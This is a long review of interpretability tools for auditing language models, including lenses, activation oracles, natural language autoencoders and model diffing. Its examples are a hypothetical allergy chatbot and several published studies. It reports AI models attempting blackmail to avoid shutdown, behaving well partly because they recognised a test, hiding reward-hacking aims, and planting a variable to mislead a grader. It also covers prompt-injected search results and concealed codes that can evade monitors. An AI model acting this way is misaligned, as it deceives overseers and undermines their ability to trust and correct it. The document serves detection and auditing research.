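In one of the paper's auditing cases, an automated auditor gave Claude Opus 4.5 invented search results alleging that Anthropic had disbanded its interpretability team. The model's reply didn't mention them, but at a token inside the results, the lens's readout was full of words such as "fake", "injection" and "fraud". The model had apparently classed the text as a prompt injection, an attempt to manipulate it through material it reads. An auditor who saw only the reply couldn't tell whether the model had done this or had failed to notice the results.

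A second case concerns the model's belief that it is being tested. Sonnet 4.5 played an email assistant that learns that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut the assistant down. "Fake" and "fictional" appeared in the readout early in the prompt. When the researchers removed the directions for 28 such tokens, the share of runs in which the model said the scenario was a test fell from 71% to 3%, and blackmail attempts rose from 0 to 13 out of 180. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) concludes that the model's original good behavior may have depended partly on recognising the test.

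That conclusion is plausible, but *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, which Anthropic invited, points out a confounder. Removing the direction for "fake" may stop the model from writing the word, and the model may act differently because it hasn't written that it is in a test. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of silently recognizing the test from the effect of writing that recognition down.

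The lens also revealed the words "reward" and "bias" in a test model trained to please biased scoring systems and conceal that aim. They appeared in the readout at the start of the model's replies, even to simple arithmetic questions. They never appeared for a comparison model without the hidden aim, and neither word appeared in the logit lens readout for the test model. The reviewer was impressed but warned that training a model on a narrow aim may make it represent that aim all the time, while it might not do so for traits it picked up by accident.

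It is less clear how often such readings mislead. In a comment on the review, a reader described testing a public version of the lens on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that silently followed hints. The lens scored 0.746 at detecting this, compared with 0.690 for a classifier that only counted words in the transcript, and the difference was smaller than the margin the reader had set in advance. On control prompts without hints, the lens scored 0.591. The reader called this chance, but the reported interval was 0.532 to 0.659, so if guessing scores 0.5, the lens may have picked up something spurious. The result is weak evidence either way because it comes from one test on one small model.

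### How further training changes the readout

Comparing a chat model with its base model shows what fine-tuning adds. In one prompt, a user mentions taking 8,000 mg of Tylenol, a dangerous overdose, and reports that the pain is gone. Partway through that message, the tuned model's readout contained "unsafe", "dangerous" and "WARNING", while the base model's contained "pain", "now" and "feels". When the dose was a normal 1,000 mg, the tuned model's readout contained "safely" and "safe" instead. Because the assistant's reactions appeared before its turn began, the user's message is a good place for an auditor of the Dorvexin chatbot to read activations.

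The tuned model's activations also seemed to reflect objections that were missing from its output. The researchers found questions on which the model clearly preferred one option, such as animal welfare versus cheap food, and prefilled its reply with the other option. "BUT" then became prominent in the readout, much more than in the base model. Yet the model still argued for the prefilled option in 88% of cases. An auditor who prefills a reply could treat a prominent "BUT" as a hint that the model would otherwise have answered differently.

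Gurnee and colleagues then tried to change the readout with a method they call counterfactual reflection training. They cut off about 10,000 of Haiku 4.5's task transcripts at random points and asked the model to reflect, for instance on the most honest thing to do next. The model wrote its replies with ethical principles in its context, and the researchers then trained it to give the same replies when the principles were absent. They trained it only on the reflections, not on its actions in the tasks.

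Training nonetheless improved the model's conduct on tests that did not prompt it to reflect. In transcripts where an agent had invented a software bug, the average dishonesty score of the model's progress reports fell from 0.25 to 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. Words such as "ethical" and "honestly" became more common in the readout before the model wrote anything. Removing 176 directions associated with such words raised the trained model's score back to 0.22 and left the untrained model's score at 0.25. On a second test, where the model was instructed to deceive users, training cut the score from 0.38 to 0.05, and removing such directions reversed only part of the improvement.

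The result is relevant to suppression because it links the answers a model would give about a concept to how it represents that concept when it isn't asked. If each affects the other, training a chatbot to deny the night-vision problem could also make "night" rarer in its readouts. The study did not test this.

### Is this just what training would produce?

The paper likens the lens directions to a global workspace, which in one theory of the brain makes selected information available to many processes at once. Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, see several close similarities. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* takes a more sober view and explains why one would expect ordinary training to produce something like this.

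A model that works out the answer to a two-step question before writing anything has to keep the result of the first step in its activations, because later layers can't get it from anywhere else. If many parts of the network produce or use the concept "basketball", they can share one direction for it instead of each learning a separate one. Any direction could work, but the one that leads the model to output the word "basketball" is a natural choice because training constantly adjusts the model to predict words.

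Gurnee and colleagues offer a similar explanation, suggesting that the workspace may be verbal because a language model can act only by producing tokens. They also found the structure in a base model, so reward training didn't create it. If this explanation is right, the similarity to the brain is less surprising, but the swapping experiments are still equally good evidence that the model uses these directions. The explanation also predicts that the lens could miss a concept that one part of the network produces and only one other part uses, because such a concept doesn't need a shared direction.

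### Replications and newer lenses

The reviewer and two collaborators reproduced several of the experiments on Qwen 3.6 27B, with a lens computed from only 25 texts. *J-Lens* reports that on the much smaller GPT-2, the Jacobian lens ranked the correct answer lower than the logit lens did at all 11 layers tested, even with 150 texts. This was partly expected, because Gurnee and colleagues had found their lens worse at predicting the next token. But the Jacobian lens also did worse on a task chosen because it was expected to do better there. Too little data is an unlikely cause, since ten texts were enough for a good lens on Sonnet 4.5. The structure may be weaker in small models, a possibility the original paper left open.

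Even in large models, readouts from the first third of the layers are mostly noise. *R-lens* changes the backward calculation that produces J to limit the build-up of errors, and gives clearer readouts at early layers. The J++ lens (Ayonrinde and Lindsey, *Circuits Updates*, October 2026) combines that change with a different way of averaging. The original average counts every token equally, including some that contribute mostly noise. The J++ lens sorts each layer's activations into clusters, computes a Jacobian for each cluster and learns how to weight the clusters, mostly by discarding those that give poor readouts. It also filters out irrelevant words. Ayonrinde and Lindsey report that it finds intermediate steps more reliably than either earlier lens, but present the work as preliminary.

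### What a list of words can miss

A lens that reads single tokens can't list "night vision" as one entry, though it might list "night" and "vision" separately and leave the auditor to connect them. Gurnee and colleagues' template lens extends the list to about 12,700 chosen words, including longer ones. For each word, it averages the activations just before the word would naturally appear, then contrasts them with those for other words. In the email scenario, the template lens gave "blackmail" where the ordinary lens gave only "black". Someone still has to choose the words, and like the tuned lens, it sometimes shows the final answer instead of the intermediate steps. A sparse autoencoder doesn't depend on tokens, but its dictionary is fixed once training ends and may have no feature for a rare side effect.

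A list of concepts also leaves out how they relate. "Dorvexin", "night" and "driving" would fit a chatbot that represents the drug as dangerous for night driving just as well as one that represents it as safe. Free-text descriptions of activations can express the difference, but they are more likely to include made-up details.

The hardest case is a chatbot that never retrieves the fact. According to the reviewer's account of factual recall, a model reading "Michael Jordan" retrieves basketball, Chicago and much else at the name itself, before it can tell which fact it will need, so "night" might likewise appear at the word "Dorvexin". But a chatbot that declines all questions about side effects may only have to recognise the subject, and the line-width experiment shows that a number can be absent from the readout until a question requires it. An auditor would do better to ask a question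 that requires the fact, such as which allergy drug suits someone who drives a lorry from dusk to dawn, and to read the activations before the chatbot answers.

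## Translating activations into sentences

Researchers have trained language models to write whole sentences about activations. The two main designs are activation oracles, which answer an auditor's questions about an activation, and natural language autoencoders, which describe an activation without needing a question.

### Asking an oracle

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained oracles for four models, including Gemma 2 9B and Claude Haiku 3.5. Each oracle is a copy of the model it reads, plus a small set of extra weights. A typical prompt is "Layer 18: ? ? ? Is this a positive sentiment?", where the question marks are placeholders. At each placeholder, the program adds an activation v from the model under study to the oracle's own activation h:

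h′ = h + ‖h‖ × v/‖v‖

The formula rescales v to ‖h‖, the length of the vector h, so the oracle can accept activations from any layer.

The oracle was trained on about a million questions with known answers, of three types. In the first, the oracle receives only activations from a conversation and answers questions about the assistant's instructions, such as to talk like a pirate. The second type consists of yes-or-no questions about a text, such as whether a film review is positive or a statement is true. In the third, the oracle has to produce up to 20 tokens that came before or after the ones whose activations it receives. Examples of this third type can be made from any document without labelling.

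None of the oracles' training activations came from a model with a secret. Karvonen and colleagues tested the oracles on Cywiński and colleagues' models, including 20 versions of Gemma 2 9B that give hints about a secret word but never write it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier white-box method. On a version of Llama 3.3 70B that silently follows encoded instructions, the scores were closer, at 59% and 52%.

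An oracle's correct answer can come from its own weights instead of the activation. If an auditor makes an oracle from an earlier version of the Dorvexin chatbot, the oracle's weights already encode the night-vision fact. An activation that only identifies the drug could then be enough for the oracle to output the fact, even if later training had erased it from the chatbot.

One experiment avoids this problem. Karvonen and colleagues fine-tuned models on facts about 100 fictional people, then gave each model only the words "My name is" and a name. An oracle made from the original model, which had not been trained on these people, was used to name their favourite food, sport and so on. Oracles for the open models were right about 14% of the time, compared with about 5% for untrained copies, and the Haiku oracle was right 35% of the time. The oracles must have read some of the facts from the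 activations. The fine-tuned models had also learned the facts unevenly, since they answered over 80% of open questions correctly but did little better than chance on yes-or-no versions.

Oracles also often guess, because their training doesn't teach them to express uncertainty. A team at Anthropic that trained its own oracles found that rewording a question could shift their scores by 10% in either direction. When the team asked one oracle about a request to bypass electronic locks, it made up an explanation about memorable brand names. A question about night vision could likewise lead an oracle to make up an answer on that subject.

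### Describing an activation and rebuilding it

In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, the same team (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) developed a method that needs neither questions nor known answers. It uses two models, called the describer and the rebuilder here. The describer receives one activation and writes four or five short passages about it. The rebuilder receives only those passages and tries to reproduce the activation. If the rebuilder succeeds, the passages must contain much of the information in the activation.

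The describer is a full copy of the model under study. It reads a fixed prompt in which the activation takes the place of one token. The rebuilder is a copy that stops at the layer the activation came from, followed by a learned linear adjustment. Training minimises

L = average of ‖h − ĥ‖²

where h is the original activation, scaled to length one, and ĥ is the rebuilt one. To report progress, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues use the fraction of variance explained:

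variance explained = 1 − L/L₀

where L₀ is the error from always guessing the average activation. If L₀ were 0.8 and L were 0.24, the fraction would be 0.7.

Training has a preparatory stage and then a loop:

1. Prepare both models with a warm start. Without one, the describer writes nonsense, because it has never encountered an activation in place of a word. The researchers cut texts off at random points and had Claude Opus 4.5 list what a language model would most need to consider there to predict the next words. They fine-tuned the describer to write this list from the activation at the cut, and the rebuilder to produce the activation from the list.
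2. Have the describer write several descriptions of a new activation, and have the rebuilder turn each one into a vector. The reward for a description is −‖h − ĥ‖².
3. Update the describer by reinforcement learning, which makes descriptions with above-average rewards more likely. A KL penalty keeps its writing close to the style of the warm start.
4. Update the rebuilder by ordinary regression, adjusting its weights to reduce its error on the same descriptions. Return to step 2.

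Suppose the describer writes three descriptions of the chatbot's activation at the word "Dorvexin", with these made-up errors:

| Description | Squared error | Reward compared with the average |
| --- | --- | --- |
| An allergy drug that is risky for driving at night | 0.22 | +0.13 |
| An allergy drug | 0.26 | +0.09 |
| A brand of paint | 0.57 | −0.22 |

The update makes the first two descriptions more likely. But most of the reward comes from recognising an allergy drug, and the warning adds only 0.04.

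The warm start typically brought the variance explained to 0.3–0.4, and the loop raised it to 0.6–0.8 for Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6. The gain was roughly linear in the logarithm of the number of training steps, so each further improvement of the same size takes several times more steps than the last. Descriptions also became more informative on tests with known answers, though sometimes only slightly. For example, the score for Opus 4.6 on one set of classification questions rose from 83% to 86%.

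Even at 0.8, a fifth of the variance remains unexplained, and a suppressed fact could easily be part of it. A description that doesn't mention night vision is therefore weak evidence that the chatbot lacks the fact.

### Replies in Russian

Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in another language. In one case, a distressed user mentioned vodka, and the model replied in Russian. The descriptions of the model's activations referred to Russian well before the word "vodka" appeared, as though the model had inferred that the user's first language was Russian. When the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne", the model still replied in Russian.

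Fraser-Taliente and colleagues then counted mentions of languages in the descriptions for five conversations that had switched to Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic and Spanish. In each, the descriptions mentioned the language of the eventual reply long before the reply began, and rarely mentioned other foreign languages.

This suggested a mistake in the training data. If somebody had translated the prompts into English but left the replies in the original language, training would reward the model for guessing a user's "real" language from faint clues. The team searched for such examples and found them. This strongly supports the descriptions, because the search could have found none. Retraining the model without the faulty examples would further test whether they caused the behavior.

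An auditor using an oracle would have had to think to ask whether the user was Russian, and the question itself might have prompted a yes. A description that mentions Russian without such a question is better evidence.

### Suspecting a test without mentioning it

Opus 4.6 took a blackmail test similar to the one in which Sonnet 4.5 played an email assistant. It didn't attempt blackmail or mention a test in its written reasoning. But one description of its activations read "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

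To measure how common this is, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues picked 50 random tokens from each transcript's replies and had an automatic grader read the 50 descriptions. If any of them referred to a test, the whole transcript counted as showing awareness. The grader agreed with two of the researchers on 97% of 186 descriptions. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, gives some of the rates:

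| Source of transcripts | Share showing awareness |
| --- | --- |
| SWE-bench Verified, a test of programming skill | 26% |
| A test for destructive actions while coding | 16% |
| Anthropic's own use of its coding tool | 4% (2 of 50) |
| Conversations on claude.ai whose users had agreed to their use in training | Under 1% |

The 4% comes from the full paper and is based on two transcripts, both of conversations about designing evaluations. In the destructive-actions test, the model never wrote that it suspected a test. The measured rate of suspicion exceeded 5% on ten of the 16 evaluations, and on seven of those ten the model never mentioned its suspicion.

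The percentages depend heavily on the rule that one description in 50 is enough to flag a transcript. If mentions of a test were spread evenly and independently, a rate of 0.6% per description would flag 26% of transcripts. The rule can also miss a model's awareness that it is being tested. On the blackmail test, the model wrote about its suspicion more often than the descriptions revealed it, apparently because the 50 tokens seldom fell near the relevant passage. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using the rates only for comparisons.

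They also tried to change the model's suspicion. Adding a steering vector for being tested raised the measured rate on all six evaluations where they tried it, and subtracting the vector lowered it. In another control, Claude rewrote the prompts of 11 evaluations to be more realistic. For example, a formal multiple-choice question about an unknown compound became a message from someone who had just made it in the lab and wanted to identify it. The measured rate fell or stayed the same on all 11, although several differences were within the noise.

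In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld (2026) accept that something in the activations distinguishes tests from ordinary use, but question whether it is a belief about being tested. A representation of "artificial-looking prompt" or "benchmark formatting" would respond to the same changes. This objection is strongest for the programming test. The grader there counted phrases such as "consistent with swebench task format", but a model can recognise a format without concluding that nobody will use its code.

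The descriptions can also reveal more specific reasoning. During training, Claude Mythos Preview had to complete a task without using macros. It used one anyway and added the variable "No_macro_used=True" to its script. The descriptions referred to a grader and to the variable as a way to mislead it, but the model's output never mentioned a grader or any intent to mislead one. The misleading variable is itself evidence that the model considered some kind of check.

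### An audit with and without the training data

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also asked an automated auditor, based on Claude Sonnet 4.6, to find the common cause of a test model's odd habits. The model, a version of Haiku 3.5, had learned from invented documents that scoring systems have certain biases, and it exploited those biases while hiding that it was doing so.

Without access to the training data, the auditor found the cause in 12% to 15% of its investigations when it could use an autoencoder that translates activations into sentences, and in less than 3% when it couldn't. In a typical successful investigation, it got the model to add chocolate to a recipe, read the autoencoder's descriptions of activations along the reply, and found a phrase like "known reward model biases". Sparse autoencoders didn't reliably help, because they revealed individual biases but not the idea that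 connected them.

How much the autoencoder helped depended on which training data the auditor could search. When the auditor could search only the pretraining documents, it found the invented ones almost immediately, and the autoencoder added nothing. When it could search all the training data, it looked mostly in the later stages, which didn't contain the invented documents, and the autoencoder helped again. Outside auditors rarely have access to training data, so the comparison without it matters most to them.

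There are three reasons for caution. The auditor still failed at least 85% of the time without the data. The researchers had also changed the grading rules to give more credit for evidence from inside the model, after finding that the old rules undervalued it. The results also depended on the layer, since an autoencoder trained on a later layer produced text that mentioned specific biases but not their common cause.

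The describer started as a copy of the test model, so it may have recalled the invented documents from its own weights instead of reading them from the activation. That would still show that the test model had learned about them. The same holds for Dorvexin if the auditor copies the current chatbot. But a description drawn from the copy's memory can't show that the chatbot was using the fact at that moment.

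### Invented details

Descriptions often contain confabulations, which are plausible details with no basis in the text. When Opus 4.6 was about to complete a rhyme about a rabbit, one description quoted the line "Wearing my white jacket", which wasn't in the prompt. Another description, for a passage on Korean historical records, named a source that the passage didn't mention.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues compared claims in the descriptions with the original texts and found patterns that help separate true claims from false ones. Claims about the general theme were more often true than claims about names or quotations. Claims that recurred in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens were also more reliable. Deleting a true claim usually made the rebuilt activation less accurate than deleting a false one did, but this effect was too noisy to tell whether an individual claim was true. They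 advise reading the descriptions for themes and confirming important findings by other means.

They followed this advice in a test where a rigged calculator returned 492 for a sum whose answer was 491. Opus 4.6 reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict. The descriptions suggested that it had already worked out the answer and was relying on that. Attribution graphs, which trace how internal features contribute to an output, supported this account. The descriptions also mentioned deception, but only at the misreported answer, so the researchers concluded that the model had noticed the mismatch rather than planned to deceive.

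*Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia et al., 2026) checked the four autoencoders that Anthropic had released for open models. Depending on the model, the source text contradicted or did not support between 76% and 93% of the claims in the autoencoders' descriptions. The descriptions were still informative enough that a language model that read only a description could pick the text's real continuation out of ten candidates at least 96% of the time.

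A claim that the text doesn't support can still be true of the model. A plan to end a line with "rabbit" has no support in the text before the rhyme, and neither does an unstated suspicion of being tested. If a description of the Dorvexin chatbot mentioned night vision, this check would class the claim as unsupported because the user hadn't mentioned it. Comparison with the text can show how prone a describer is to invention, but it can't separate true from false claims about what the model leaves unsaid, which are the claims an auditor most wants to check.

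More training doesn't solve the problem. In the Claude models, the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat as the rebuilt activations improved. Lek and colleagues trained autoencoders for three open models with the same method and found that unsupported claims and writing defects increased.

### Why a good copy doesn't make the text true

The reward depends only on the rebuilt activation. Suppose the describer writes "a warning about night driving" whenever it receives an activation for any allergy drug. The rebuilder will learn to turn that phrase into a typical activation for an allergy drug, so the error will be low. The phrase identifies the activation correctly even if the chatbot represents all those drugs as safe for drivers. Šekrst and Geld base their main criticism on this difference between identifying an activation and describing it.

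In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) found such private codes in small artificial models, where the true content of every activation was known. The codes appeared in all five runs of standard training. Dingeto exposed them by replacing the rebuilder with one that had never trained alongside the describer. The share of coded claims that affected the rebuilt activation then fell from 53–89% to 8–23%, while true claims kept their effect.

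Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for hidden codes by paraphrasing descriptions, shuffling their parts and translating them into French. These changes did little harm to the rebuilt activations, which is good evidence against a code that depends on exact wording. But a code that depends on meaning would survive translation, so if a sentence about night driving stood for allergy drugs, the French version would still work. The independent rebuilder is the better test for codes of this kind.

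Dingeto found a different weakness in a released autoencoder for Qwen 2.5 7B. The rebuilt activations scored 0.84, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, but the overall theme seems to account for most of that score. When Dingeto changed 1,517 specific claims one at a time, only about 2% of the changes made the score noticeably worse. The true figure is probably higher, because the test recovered a topic known to be in the activation only 28% of the time.

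*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) gives a possible reason, conjecturing that even an ideal autoencoder can identify every activation without indicating which of two rival accounts is true. Two descriptions that differ in a single claim, such as whether Dorvexin is safe or dangerous at night, lead to almost the same rebuilt activation, whereas descriptions of different activations differ in many places. The conjecture is unproven, and the paper regards its strongest version as probably false.

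Researchers can also test a claim in a description by editing it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number but told it that even numbers earn a reward. The model usually gave an even number. They changed "rewarded" to "penalized" in the description of the model's activations, converted both versions back into activations, and steered the model with the difference. It then gave odd numbers more often than after steering with a random vector. Because the edit didn't mention odd numbers, they take this as evidence that the description had captured a belief behind the choice. Šekrst and Geld reply that the steering may simply act like a new instruction in the prompt. The result was also fragile, and apparently can't be reproduced through Anthropic's public service.

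Lek and colleagues propose changing the reward. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point left, right, up or down. The description "horizontal" rules out two of these directions, but it doesn't improve the rebuilder's single best guess, because the average of left and right is still zero. Their method, Flow-NLA, instead trains the rebuilder to remove noise from an activation. The description "horizontal" helps with this task, so the describer is rewarded for it. On three models, this kept much of the gain in useful information and limited the growth in unsupported claims, though it still doesn't reward truth directly.

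### Looking up similar activations

Balasubramanian and Feizi (2026), in *Retrieval is Enough*, ask whether trained describers reveal anything that a search through ordinary text wouldn't. Their system, HARP, stores 26 million activations from about 3,900 documents, each with the text around it. Given a new activation, a language model (GPT-4o mini) looks up the most similar ones, reads their texts and guesses a common theme. It then averages some of the retrieved activations into a direction u of length one and removes that direction from the activation a:

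a′ = a − (a · u)u

A search with a′ can then reveal a second theme. At the word "Dorvexin", the first search would probably return passages about medicines. If the activation also represented the danger to drivers, a later search might return passages about driving in the dark. HARP retrieves real passages instead of generating them, although the language model can misinterpret what they have in common. HARP also returns each direction, which a researcher can test separately.

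HARP needs no training, but it did better than an oracle on most tasks with Gemma 2 9B. Its AUROC for distinguishing a concept from closely related ones was 0.86, compared with 0.76 for the oracle. On models that hide the user's gender, HARP was right 94% of the time, the oracle 91% and a sparse autoencoder 72%. On the 20 secret-word models, the oracle led with 80%, ahead of HARP at 73% (with a single search per activation) and the sparse autoencoder at 51%.

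The oracle's 80% isn't comparable with the 21% that Karvonen and colleagues reported for the same models, because Balasubramanian and Feizi also accepted related words, such as "music" for "song", and read the activation at a single well-chosen token.

They suggest thinking of a trained oracle as a "lossy database", a compressed copy of its training examples. The secret-word result fits this description, since one search recovers most of what the oracle finds. But the secret words were common, such as "moon" and "gold", and any large collection of text has many close matches for them. A search is less likely to find a match for a specific relation between a rare drug and night vision. HARP did poorly on summaries of US legislation until the researchers added some legal documents. They didn't compare HARP with a natural language autoencoder, so we don't know whether a search could have connected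 the Russian replies to the user's supposed first language.

### Use at Anthropic

Anthropic used natural language autoencoders in its checks of Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview before release. The compute they require limits how widely Anthropic can use them. For Gemma 3 27B, a medium-sized model, the reinforcement learning alone took a day and a half on 16 high-end processors. A trained autoencoder generates about 500 tokens to describe each activation, so describing every token of a 10,000-token conversation would produce about five million tokens. Auditors therefore have to choose which parts of a long conversation to read.

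In December 2026, Lindsey reported that Anthropic's interpretability team had shifted from trying to explain models completely to research likely to help with safety immediately or within 18 months. Lindsey describes a growing need to investigate unwanted behavior, where the question is often what a model was "thinking" when it acted. An investigator can check an autoencoder's descriptions against training data and new experiments, as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did with the Russian replies. There is usually no time for such checks when a monitor has to decide whether to interrupt a conversation.

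## Comparing a fine-tuned model with the model it was made from

An auditor who examines only one model has to judge whether a finding is unusual. Suppression changes a model, so the version from before the change is a natural comparison. Suppose the Dorvexin chatbot's developers kept the version from before reward training and drew 1,000 replies from it and 1,000 from the later version. Night vision would come up in about 20 of the earlier version's replies and probably in none of the later version's.

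Comparing the models' probabilities reveals more than comparing their replies. At the optimum of reward training, a one-point penalty with β = 0.25 multiplies the odds of the warning by e⁻⁴, however rare the warning was initially. Even if the developers didn't suspect night vision, they could use the later version to compute the probability of each of the earlier version's replies, then read the ones whose probability fell most. In practice, the warnings would be mixed with everything else that training discouraged.

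Researchers call this kind of comparison model diffing. They compare four things:

| What they compare | Formula | Possible sign of a suppressed warning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Scores for the next token v | Δ(v) = ℓ_new(v) − ℓ_old(v) | "Night" scores lower in text about Dorvexin |
| Activations on the same text | δ = h_new − h_old | A direction that steers replies away from warnings |
| Learned features | Rᵢ = ‖dᵢ,new‖ / (‖dᵢ,new‖ + ‖dᵢ,old‖) | A feature for impaired vision with R near 0 |
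| Weights | ΔW = W_new − W_old | A part of the change whose removal restores the warning |

Most published experiments look for something that fine-tuning added. The same subtractions can also reveal what fine-tuning took away, but success at finding planted traits is only indirect evidence that they would find missing ones.

### Output scores

In *Diff Mining*, Kocher, West and colleagues (2026) compare the scores (logits) that a fine-tuned model and the original model give to every possible next token. They recommend using about 1,000 ordinary texts. At each of the first 30 tokens of a text, the method keeps the 100 vocabulary entries whose scores rose most after fine-tuning. It then ranks entries by how often they were kept. For example, a model fine-tuned on cake baking may score "cake" slightly higher even in unrelated text, although the increase is too small to change its replies.

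The researchers tried this method on a version of Llama 3.3 70B that had learned 52 supposed biases of scoring systems and had then been trained to hide them. The method found tokens related to at least a third of the biases, such as "chocolate" for the belief that scoring systems favour recipes containing it. Several spellings of "AI" ranked near the top, which fits the biases' common theme. But the researchers had the full list of biases when they matched tokens to them. An auditor who saw only "decimal" or "population" would know which subject to investigate but not what the model had learned about it.

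The results also depend on the text used. Colour words appeared when the researchers used Spanish or multilingual text, and one of the biases concerned colour words in Spanish replies. An auditor looking for the Dorvexin warning should therefore use texts about medicines and keep the tokens whose scores fell.

An auditor can also exaggerate the difference and let the model write:

ℓ = ℓ_new + α(ℓ_new − ℓ_old)

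A positive α strengthens what training added. Setting α to −1 gives back the earlier model, and −2 moves the same distance again past it. If a single token decided whether the chatbot gives the warning, α = −2 would raise the odds from the original 2 to 98 to about 1.1 to 1, so the warning would appear in roughly half of the replies. Kocher and colleagues point out that the amplification needed to bring out a very unlikely token may make the text incoherent.

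### Activations on unrelated text

The best-known experiment with activations is by Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*. They ran each fine-tuned model and its original on 10,000 samples of web text that had nothing to do with the fine-tuning. At the middle layer, they averaged the difference at each of the first five token positions, j:

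δ̄ⱼ = average of (h_new,ⱼ − h_old,ⱼ)

They then turned these averages into lists of tokens using the logit lens and Patchscope, which inserts the average difference into a prompt about repeating words and records which word the model predicts. They also steered the fine-tuned model to get whole sentences, adding αδ̄ⱼ at every token while it answered 20 ordinary chat prompts. An automatic search chose the largest α that kept the text coherent.

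One test model had learned a preference for cats from training on sequences of numbers. Its token list included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". When the researchers steered it and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, its response began with a "cozy cat coffee". A model trained on risky financial advice, when steered and given the same request, promoted high-growth stocks. For each original model, between 20% and 80% of the top 20 Patchscope tokens were relevant at the most informative position.

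The study covered 33 test models, built from seven originals with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Twenty had learned a false fact from invented documents, for example that Kansas voters had accepted an abortion ban. Six had been trained on harmful advice, six gave hints about a secret word, and one was the model with a preference for cats. An agent based on GPT-5 had to describe the fine-tuning using the token lists and the steered replies. It could also send a limited number of prompts to both the original and the fine-tuned model. A baseline agent received ordinary replies instead of the token lists and steered replies. An automatic grader scored the descriptions from 1 to 5.

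| Agent | Prompts allowed | Test models with grade 2 or higher | Grade 4 or higher |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| With activation differences | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| With activation differences | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| Baseline | 50 | 39% | 1% |

The baseline agent could also question both models, and it reached 39% by comparing their replies. The 91% depends on lenient grading, because a description of a false-fact model earned a 2 just for naming the core topic. The agent usually identified the topic of the training, but much less often what the training had taught.

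### Why these traces may be unrealistically strong

Minder and colleagues raise the main objection to their own result, which is that it may not extend to ordinary chatbots. When every training example concerns the same subject, a model can improve its predictions by representing that subject all the time. This wouldn't help in an ordinary chatbot's training, where the examples cover many subjects.

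To test this explanation, they replaced the part of the fine-tuned activation that lies along δ̄ with the original model's:

h′ = h_new − P h_new + P h_old, where P = δ̄δ̄ᵀ/‖δ̄‖²

The models became worse at predicting their fine-tuning data. Two of the three became better at predicting ordinary web text, as one would expect if the trace was a form of overfitting. The third, a small Gemma model, had changed so much that replacing almost any direction did some harm.

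Mixing unrelated web text into the fine-tuning data weakened the traces. Even one web sample for every ten invented documents reduced them substantially. With equal amounts of each, no agent averaged a grade above 2. Weaker learning explains some of this, since the false facts were also less firmly established in the smallest Llama model. Kocher and colleagues found more relevant tokens in output scores than in activation differences at every mixture they tried, up to twice as much unrelated data as fine-tuning data. A trace can therefore fade from the average activation and still be detectable in the outputs.

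Broad chat training left almost no readable traces in the activation difference. Minder and colleagues compared three pretrained models with their chat versions and found no clear advantage for the difference over ordinary activations. The one exception was a set of seven Chinese phrases, such as "under the condition", whose relevance they couldn't establish. They had to judge relevance against a public chat dataset because they lacked the real training data. Models adapted to medical, food or satellite images showed weak traces that sometimes let the agent identify the subject.

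We can therefore infer little about the Dorvexin chatbot from the 91% result if its reward training covered thousands of subjects. Losing one fact about one drug would barely change an average over random web pages. An average over texts about allergy drugs might work better, but these experiments didn't test such targeted text.

### Features learned from both models

A crosscoder is a sparse autoencoder trained on two models at once. It turns their activations on the same text into one list of feature strengths zᵢ, then rebuilds each model's activation with its own set of directions:

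ĥ_old = Σ zᵢ dᵢ,old and ĥ_new = Σ zᵢ dᵢ,new

The ratio Rᵢ compares the lengths of a feature's two directions. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025) classifies a feature as chat-only if Rᵢ is above 0.9, shared if it is between 0.4 and 0.6, and base-only if it is below 0.1. An auditor looking for concepts lost in fine-tuning would start with the base-only features.

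These labels can be wrong. When the crosscoder was trained with the usual penalty on feature strengths, most of the features labeled chat-only were suspect. In some cases the base model represented the same concept, but the crosscoder reconstructed it there using other features. The reverse error would make the chat model appear to have lost a concept it still represented.

Small changes are also easy to miss, because a crosscoder can use only a limited number of features at a time and gains most by spending them on what the models share. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, reserve some features for differences and add a penalty for failing to predict the change:

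‖(h_new − h_old) − Σ zᵢ(dᵢ,new − dᵢ,old)‖²

The sum covers only the reserved features. On ten test models, this method found features that could strengthen or weaken the planted behavior, and it performed about as well as the activation-difference method. All ten models had narrow training, so the objection about unnaturally strong traces applies too.

In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) compared two models with ordinary, broad training, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B. They reserved some features for each model and found a Qwen feature for agreement with the Chinese Communist Party. Qwen normally refused a question about Tiananmen Square, but it answered more truthfully when they subtracted the feature and gave something close to propaganda when they added it. This is good evidence that comparing models can locate a mechanism of suppression in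 a widely used model, although Jiralerspong and Bricken already expected such a feature from earlier work on censorship.

Another, unexpected finding was a feature in OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B that controls refusals to reproduce copyrighted text. When that feature was subtracted, the model stopped refusing, but the text it produced was usually made up. Removing a refusal therefore doesn't prove that the model had the information.

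Most features the method flagged as exclusive to one model did not correspond to any meaningful difference in behavior. "Exclusive" means only that the other model has no matching direction, so Llama may well represent the Party's positions in some other way. In early trials, the method also struggled to compare a base model with its own fine-tuned version, which is the comparison an auditor looking for suppression would most want.

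### The strongest direction of the weight change

Singular value decomposition rewrites the change in a weight matrix as a sum of simple parts, strongest first:

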